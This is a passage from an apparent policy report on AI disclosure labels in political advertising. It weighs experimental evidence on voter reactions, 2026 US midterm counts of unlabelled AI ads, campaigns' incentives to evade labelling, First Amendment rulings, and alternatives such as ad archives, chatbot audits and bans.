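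That result makes a large electoral penalty less plausible, but it concerns what people think after reading about campaigns' practices, whereas a voter who sees a label on a particular candidate's ad has someone specific to blame. Party loyalty would also limit any penalty, since most voters would need more than one misleading video to abandon a party they have supported for years.

Brennen suggests looking beyond vote choice for ways a label could hurt a candidate. Political advertisements rarely change which candidate people choose, but they can help to raise money and get a candidate's own supporters to vote. Those supporters are among the people who gave labelled candidates lower ratings in the 2024 experiment. A candidate could therefore lose some donors and volunteers without losing votes to the other side. This is a sensible guess, but Brennen's team measured only ratings and sharing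 intentions, not donations or turnout.

### Backlash or accountability

The consultants regard the sponsor penalty as an unintended harm. Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* calls the same reaction in the 2024 experiment "a pretty fair response", on the grounds that voters dislike politicians who mislead them.

The case for accountability starts with what the rules cover. According to *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026), nearly all American states that require labels aim them at "materially deceptive" uses. Where only deceptive material needs a label, the label is good evidence of deception, and voters have good reason to think less of the candidate. The attack advertisements fit this view well, because viewers blamed only the candidate who had made the advertisement.

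Many consultants seem to accept that campaigns should disclose their use of AI. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports survey results in which only 20% of Republican consultants, 11% of Democratic ones and 6% of nonpartisan ones thought it ethical to make an advertisement entirely with AI and not disclose it. With disclosure, the figures rose to 68%, 56% and 41%. It is hard to call voters unreasonable for punishing concealment if the people who make the advertisements also think it is wrong.

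The case for calling it a backlash is that people also penalise campaigns that have deceived nobody. They thought worse of an organisation for using a chatbot that openly offered information and left the decision to them. In the consultants' study, a notice lowered trust in an advertisement that contained no AI. Viewers had just read that the advertisement was manipulated or generated by AI and could not have known this was false, so the result partly shows that people believe labels. But it also shows that the penalty depends on the notice rather than the campaign's conduct, so a campaign that labels harmless material out of caution could be penalised too.

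Such caution is likely, because no court has yet settled which uses of AI the state laws cover. Participants from both parties in the 2024 experiment preferred labels on every use of AI, even innocuous ones, to labels on deceptive uses alone. If lawmakers required that, a label would no longer be evidence of deception, and voters who still treated it as evidence would penalize candidates who had deceived no one.

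Sometimes viewers can already see what the notice discloses. Bridge Michigan describes a recent advertisement in which an AI-generated version of the state's attorney general, Dana Nessel, says Michigan law requires her to disclose that AI made the whole video. A voter could fairly object to putting words in a real official's mouth, but the objection would be to the impersonation, which viewers could see without the notice.

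The penalty is fair to the extent that it reflects what the campaign did. By that standard, the evidence on late discovery supports seeing the penalty as accountability, because people punished the CDC for hiding its use of AI, not for using it. The evidence on chatbots and generic disclaimers supports the consultants' complaint, though it is as much a reason for better labels as for fewer.

Changing a single word probably won't make a label fairer. In Long and colleagues' experiment, "edited by AI" hurt a message's credibility at least as much as "generated by AI". They contrast this with an earlier experiment by Altay and Gilardi on news headlines, where the harm disappeared when readers were given a definition saying that AI had only helped with a draft or made the text clearer. A definition like that needs more room than a badge and takes longer to read than most people spend on an advertisement.

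## Whether disclosure rules do their job in real campaigns

Researchers decide who sees a label in an experiment, but the sponsor usually decides in a real campaign. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, most of the sponsors that researchers caught using AI in their advertisements left the label off. Voters who don't see a label can't feel pressured by it or learn from it.

### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

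The most detailed count of AI-made political advertisements comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group at Wesleyan University that tracks American political advertising. It found less than $50,000 of spending on them for the 2024 elections. Its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) lists 33 advertisements in May 2026, with about $20 million in spending, and 164 by early September, with just under $80 million. Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that the group had found 220 videos and more than $137 million in spending by 11 October. Over 70% of the videos did not disclose the use of AI.

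Spending on AI-generated ads kept rising until the vote. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, puts the post-election total at $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. But spending on all political ads had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so known AI ads made up less than 3% of it.

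Some of the 220 videos used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake. Others made up statements by an opponent. In the Texas Senate race, Ken Paxton's campaign showed an AI-generated James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue on God and gender.

The 220 videos are certainly an undercount, and the true share without a label is probably higher than the share in that count. The Wesleyan group found advertisements by following news reports, watching for visible signs of AI and searching for AI disclaimers. Searching for disclaimers finds only labelled advertisements, and all three methods may miss an unlabelled one with convincing footage.

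In September, unlabelled advertisements made up 69% of the advertisements but 78% of the spending, so the average unlabelled advertisement received about 60% more money than the average labelled one. Campaigns may have been reluctant to label their most important advertisements, or the most expensive races may have been in places where no law required a label.

### Broken laws and missing laws

These figures do not measure how often advertisers broke the law, because no federal law requires an AI label on political advertisements. Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, reports that the 220 advertisements ran in 34 states and that 30 states require some kind of disclaimer. Those totals alone do not show how many of the 34 states had a law, and it could be as few as 14.

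An unlabelled advertisement could be legal even in a state with a law on AI in political ads. Most of these laws cover only deceptive material, so a synthetic image of a handshake probably needs no label. Some apply only close to an election. In Texas, for example, publishing a deepfake meant to injure a candidate is a crime only in the last 30 days before the vote.

About 160 of the 220 advertisements had no label, and the Wesleyan group's published totals do not show how many of those needed one. Franz and Ridout (2026), who direct the group, blame the law more than the campaigns. In *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, they attribute much of the missing disclosure to a "patchwork of state legislation".

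At least one case looks more like a breach. *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) describes an advertisement for Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York. In it, AI-generated versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, stroll through a park and have a conversation that makes them look bad. New York law requires political communications to disclose their use of AI. The video never mentions AI, although small text reading "paid for by Blakeman for New York" stays on screen throughout. The state's Democratic Party complained to the Board of Elections in August, but a complaint from the opposing party is only an allegation.

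Ignorance of the rules doesn't seem to be the main problem. When the AAPC surveyed American political consultants in March 2026, 68% were very or somewhat familiar with state laws or proposals on AI disclosure, but most had not changed how they worked.

### Why silence can pay

A campaign that labels its AI advertisements risks the sponsor penalty every time one runs, while a campaign that hides its use of AI faces it only if someone finds out. Obeying the law therefore puts the honest campaign at a disadvantage.

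Suppose a campaign has made an AI advertisement and values everything the label would cost it, in donations, volunteers and votes, at $50,000. If it leaves the label off, it has a 5% chance of getting caught. Getting caught would bring a $10,000 fine and bad publicity that the campaign values at $150,000. All these figures are invented. The expected cost of silence is:

0.05 × ($10,000 + $150,000) = $8,000

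The campaign saves $42,000 on average by breaking the law. If its rival faces the same choice, their relative positions look like this:

| | Rival labels | Rival stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Campaign labels** | Level | $42,000 behind |
| **Campaign stays silent** | $42,000 ahead | Level |

A campaign is better off not labeling its AI messages, whatever its rival does. Both campaigns might accept labeling if everyone did it, since neither would fall behind, but neither can bring that about alone. One Democratic consultant in the AAPC survey made the same point about deepfakes, warning that without real consequences the advantage would go to whichever side is "the most ruthless in making stuff up".

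A regulator could make disclosure the better choice for a campaign by raising the fine or the chance of detection. With a 5% chance of detection, the fine would have to reach $850,000. With a $10,000 fine, the chance of detection would have to exceed 31%. The EU's maximum fine of €15 million would be enough even if detection were very unlikely, but few offenders are likely to get the maximum, and a fine imposed after the election wouldn't reverse the result.

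Bad publicity is the main incentive to disclose in this example, and that part is realistic. In the experiment with the American health agency, people lost far more trust when they learned late about hidden AI use than when the agency disclosed it early. A campaign whose opponents and local reporters look for AI use might therefore decide that disclosure is safer, especially for a crude deepfake that nobody would mistake for real footage. Campaigns are most tempted to hide AI use when the synthetic footage is convincing, which is also when voters most need the label.

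Campaigns' incentive to evade a disclosure rule also depends on the label it requires. An intent disclosure halved a chatbot's effect, while an AI-identity label barely changed it, so a law requiring intent disclosures would give campaigns a much stronger reason to evade it than Article 50 does. Similarly, campaigns would have a stronger reason to evade a rule requiring the label "manipulated" on a video than one requiring milder wording.

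A third option is to avoid AI and hire actors. A mandate could push campaigns that obey it towards this option. That would satisfy people who want less AI in politics, but it would not stop a deceptive video with a good impersonator. One consultant in the AAPC survey objected to existing laws, arguing that AI dramatizations are ethically no different from using actors.

Disclosure rules would also affect the parties unevenly. Republican advertisers paid for 81% of the advertisements in the October count and Democratic advertisers for 12%. Travis Ridout, one of the group's directors, told Rogelberg that Republican voters are more likely to accept AI-generated advertisements because their leaders have supported the technology. While this gap lasts, enforcement would mostly affect Republican advertisements, and Republican voters might see the rule itself as an attack. Label experiments seldom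 measure this kind of reactance or partisan resentment against the law.

### What labels do to belief in other messages

When some AI advertisements carry a label, viewers may assume that advertisements without one contain no AI. In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found a similar pattern with fact-checks, which they called the "implied truth effect." When some false headlines carried warnings, people rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate than they otherwise would have.

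How much should a missing label reassure anyone? Suppose a viewer thinks that one political video in ten contains AI. If every such video had a label, an unlabelled one would certainly be free of AI. But if only 27% of AI videos have a label, as in the October count, the chance that an unlabelled video contains AI is:

(0.10 × 0.73) / (0.10 × 0.73 + 0.90) ≈ 7.5%

The missing label should lower the viewer's suspicion that a video is AI-made only from 10% to 7.5%. If 90% of AI videos had a label, that suspicion should fall to about 1%. When a mandate is only partly obeyed, voters who have heard that the law requires labels may therefore trust unlabelled videos too much. Nobody seems to have measured whether American voters made this mistake in 2026.

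In a poll published three weeks before the midterms, 43% of voters said that AI advertisements had fooled them during the campaign (Rafferty, 2026, *Scripps News poll*). The poll is better evidence of how uncertain voters feel than of how many were deceived, because people who never discovered that a video was fake can't report it, and others may wrongly suspect a real one. Ridout worries that this uncertainty could tempt people to stop believing anything, which would hurt candidates who tell the truth.

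An experiment in China suggests that labels can make people's beliefs less accurate. In spring 2024, 433 adults rated eight short posts on food safety and disease prevention, written by GPT-4 in the style of the social network Weibo. Four posts were accurate, and four were based on rumours that a Chinese scientific body had debunked. Each post appeared at random with or without a line of red text stating that the content "was detected as being generated by AI".

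On a five-point scale, the label made the accurate posts 0.21 points less credible. The published coefficients imply that it made the false posts about 0.71 points more credible. People with negative attitudes to AI marked the accurate labelled posts down further.

Reactance against the label can't easily explain why false posts gained credibility while accurate ones lost it. Someone who resented the red warning might believe a false post out of defiance, but that defiance should have made accurate posts more credible too. The researchers suggest that people see machines as objective, which makes rumours seem factual, but also as cold and poor at explaining, which makes good explanations less convincing.

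The label may also have merely made readers less sure of themselves. The researchers had chosen accurate posts that people found convincing and false posts that people found unconvincing, so less certainty would pull both sets of ratings towards the middle. The posts also had no author names, likes or comments, and participants knew in advance that some were false.

This result conflicts with research on English-language news, where the label "AI-generated" made people doubt both true and false headlines. It comes from one experiment on health information, in a country where people view AI more favourably than in most Western countries, so it can't predict how Americans would respond to an attack advertisement. But an AI label clearly isn't a reliable sign that something is false, and in both settings it made readers believe accurate material less.

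People may avoid content that is labelled only as possibly AI-generated. In *The paradox of AI content labeling*, Gong, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran two online experiments with 760 people on simulated pages from the video platforms Bilibili and TikTok. People were more likely to avoid content with an ambiguous label, such as "suspected" AI, than content with a clear label or none. They attribute this to the discomfort of thinking that a video looks real but may be fake, which people relieve by scrolling on. This matters for enforcement because a platform that tries to label advertisements that campaigns have left unlabelled will often only suspect that AI was used.

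### What American courts allow

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from being forced to speak as well as from censorship, so even a truthful mandatory label can be challenged. But American courts have long accepted some mandatory notices. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require factual and uncontroversial information in commercial advertisements to prevent deception, as long as the requirement isn't unduly burdensome. In *Citizens United* (2010), which also freed corporations to spend money on elections, eight of the nine justices upheld a rule requiring television advertisements to name whoever was responsible for them.

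Courts have been stricter when a required notice drowns out the message. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made unlicensed pregnancy centres include a long notice in their advertisements, in as many as 13 languages. The justices objected that the notice would obscure a short message such as "Choose Life" on a billboard. A year later, a federal appeals court blocked San Francisco from requiring health warnings to cover 20% of each advertisement for sugary drinks, partly because the city's own evidence suggested that a warning half that size would work.

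The same problem helped defeat a California law against election deepfakes. AB 2839, passed in 2024, restricted materially deceptive election content and exempted satire only if it carried a label. On a video, the label had to be at least as large as any other text on screen. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement using a synthetic Kamala Harris voice, sued, arguing that the label would fill his whole screen. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez found that a label of that size would drown out the joke. He blocked most of the law but temporarily left in force a requirement for spoken labels on audio-only material.

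In August 2025 Mendez struck down AB 2839 for violating the First Amendment. He also struck down AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election material, because federal law shields platforms from that kind of liability. Neither decision concerned AB 2355, California's simpler rule for labels on political committees' advertisements.

Kohls and a state legislator challenged Minnesota's ban on certain deepfakes, but in January 2025 a federal judge refused to suspend it, without deciding whether it was constitutional. She reasoned that the law didn't cover videos openly labelled as parody, as Kohls's were, and that the legislator had waited too long to sue.

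These cases give lawmakers a reason to prefer short factual notices. "This video uses AI" is either true or false, and it fits in a corner of the screen. "This content could mislead people" is an opinion about the sponsor's own advertisement, so a court might find it much harder to accept. An order such as "Do not let this influence your vote" would be harder still. Short factual notices are therefore the easiest to defend in court and the least likely to make readers feel that someone is trying to control them.

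But viewers in the consultants' study often missed a notice in small type, and larger type made them trust the advertiser less. A court may reject a requirement for a label big enough for everyone to notice, and evidence that the label damages a candidate would help that candidate's lawyers challenge it. California could have improved its chances in court by testing several sizes and requiring the smallest one that most viewers noticed.

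### Statements of intent and repeated labels

Intent disclosures would also be hard to verify, since an investigator can sometimes find traces of AI in a video, but not of a campaign's intentions. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warned people that their chatbot had instructions to change opinions, the warning was accurate because they had written the instructions themselves. A rule for real campaigns would rely on them to report their own intentions accurately.

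Clear Streets could mislead drivers about its chatbot's instructions without lying. It could instruct the chatbot to "inform residents about the congestion charge" and then give it only documents in favour of the charge. The notice would truthfully state that the chatbot was instructed to inform residents. But the conversation would be one-sided, and the reassuring notice might make drivers easier to persuade than if they had seen no notice.

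The AI experiments, like the older ones on forewarning, leave the effect of repetition largely unknown. People often stop noticing a familiar signal, which psychologists call habituation. If that happens with AI labels, the sponsor penalty and any reactance should fade over a campaign, but voters would also learn less from the labels. Laws that require labels on every harmless use of AI would speed this up.

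Repetition might instead strengthen reactance, as the Duke students' results suggest. To test this, researchers would have to show people labelled messages over several weeks, then check whether they still notice the label, what they remember of it and how threatened they feel. The EU's chatbot rule is still too new for Europeans to have got used to its notices.

### How the rules measure up to their purposes

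The American rules have so far done little to prevent deception. In Wittenberg and colleagues' first experiment, labels lowered belief in misleading posts by between 0.14 and 0.27 standard deviations, depending on the label. If labels had the same effect on campaign videos but appeared on only 27% of them, the average reduction would be between 0.04 and 0.07 standard deviations, and smaller still if some viewers overlooked the label. This estimate is rough because many of the 220 videos may not have been misleading. Still, missing labels weaken the policy more than any plausible amount of reactance would.

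The EU's chatbot rule is more likely to succeed in telling people when they are talking to a machine, because it applies to the provider, who can build one notice into a system that thousands of organisations use. Compliance therefore doesn't depend on each campaign's honesty. Most people in the British experiment recognised the chatbot without a label, so the notice will mainly help the minority who would otherwise mistake a machine for a volunteer. The benefit is modest, but it comes with almost no loss of persuasion or goodwill.

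Sponsor labels seem to serve their narrower purpose well. American campaigns have had decades to get used to the rules, and the duty is easy to understand because it does not depend on whether a video is "deceptive". Even the Blakeman video named its sponsor. That is only one advertisement, but it suggests that an AI rule covering a simple, checkable fact would be easier to enforce than one that depends on deception or intent. But such a rule would also put labels on harmless material.

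A label that only identifies a message as AI-generated doesn't help people trust the message as much as it deserves, because it gives no information about accuracy. It is also unlikely to reduce manipulation at scale. Disclosures of intent might reduce it, but lawmakers who required them would have to solve the problems of self-reporting and evasion.

### Archives, audits and bans

An ad archive is a public database of political advertisements that lists each one's sponsor, cost and audience. The EU's advertising regulation provides for one covering online advertisements. Voters rarely consult archives, so an archive would do little to inform them directly and would give them no notice to resent. It is useful because it helps journalists, rivals and researchers catch undisclosed AI. In the invented example, an archive that raised the chance of detection from 5% to 35% would leave a campaign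 worse off for not disclosing, even if the fine stayed the same.

Archives would work better if sponsors had to state, for each advertisement, whether AI had made any of it and which parts. It would be easier to prove that a sponsor had made a false entry than that it had failed to recognise its own video as deceptive. The Wesleyan group had to piece together its count from news reports, disclaimers and its own coders' judgement, and its spending figures relied on estimates from AdImpact, a commercial tracking company. Greenwood (2026), who calls for a common transparency baseline in *The AI Election Ad Surge*, notes that campaigns now produce more versions of their advertisements, for more screens, faster than ever before. An archive that kept only one version of each advertisement would miss much of this variation.

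Private conversations with a chatbot need a different kind of check. An election authority could require campaigns to file the chatbot's instructions, the documents it draws on and the name of the underlying model before using it on voters. Inspectors posing as voters could then test whether the filing was accurate. If they asked Clear Streets' supposedly neutral chatbot for the best argument against the charge 100 times and it avoided the question 90 times, the authority would have grounds to ask the campaign for an explanation. Campaigns would also have to file updates, since they could change the instructions the day after an inspection.

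Audits would make an intent disclosure more believable, but they wouldn't make it less of a burden for the campaign. They would also be hard on a small residents' group with a borrowed chatbot, and a government that inspects campaign messages could abuse that power. Independent auditors working from a narrow list of questions would reduce that danger. Nobody appears to have tested such a system in an election.

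Bans suit practices that a label would not make acceptable. Greenwood describes a survey by the consultants' foundation in which 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to use AI to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said. In the AAPC survey, 91% of consultants thought it unethical to present invented voters as "typical supporters" without disclosing the use of AI, and 69% still thought so with disclosure.

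Broad bans face the same constitutional objections that defeated AB 2839, because they cover satire and argument as well as fraud. A ban on lies about when, where or how to vote is easier to defend. The Supreme Court said in 2018 that it did not doubt a state's power to prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures.

Regulators can sometimes punish deceptive AI messages under existing laws that don't mention AI. Before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, thousands of voters got a call in which a synthetic copy of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant behind the calls $6 million for disguising where they came from. Someone trying to keep people from voting would not have added an AI label, though one might have spared some of those voters confusion.
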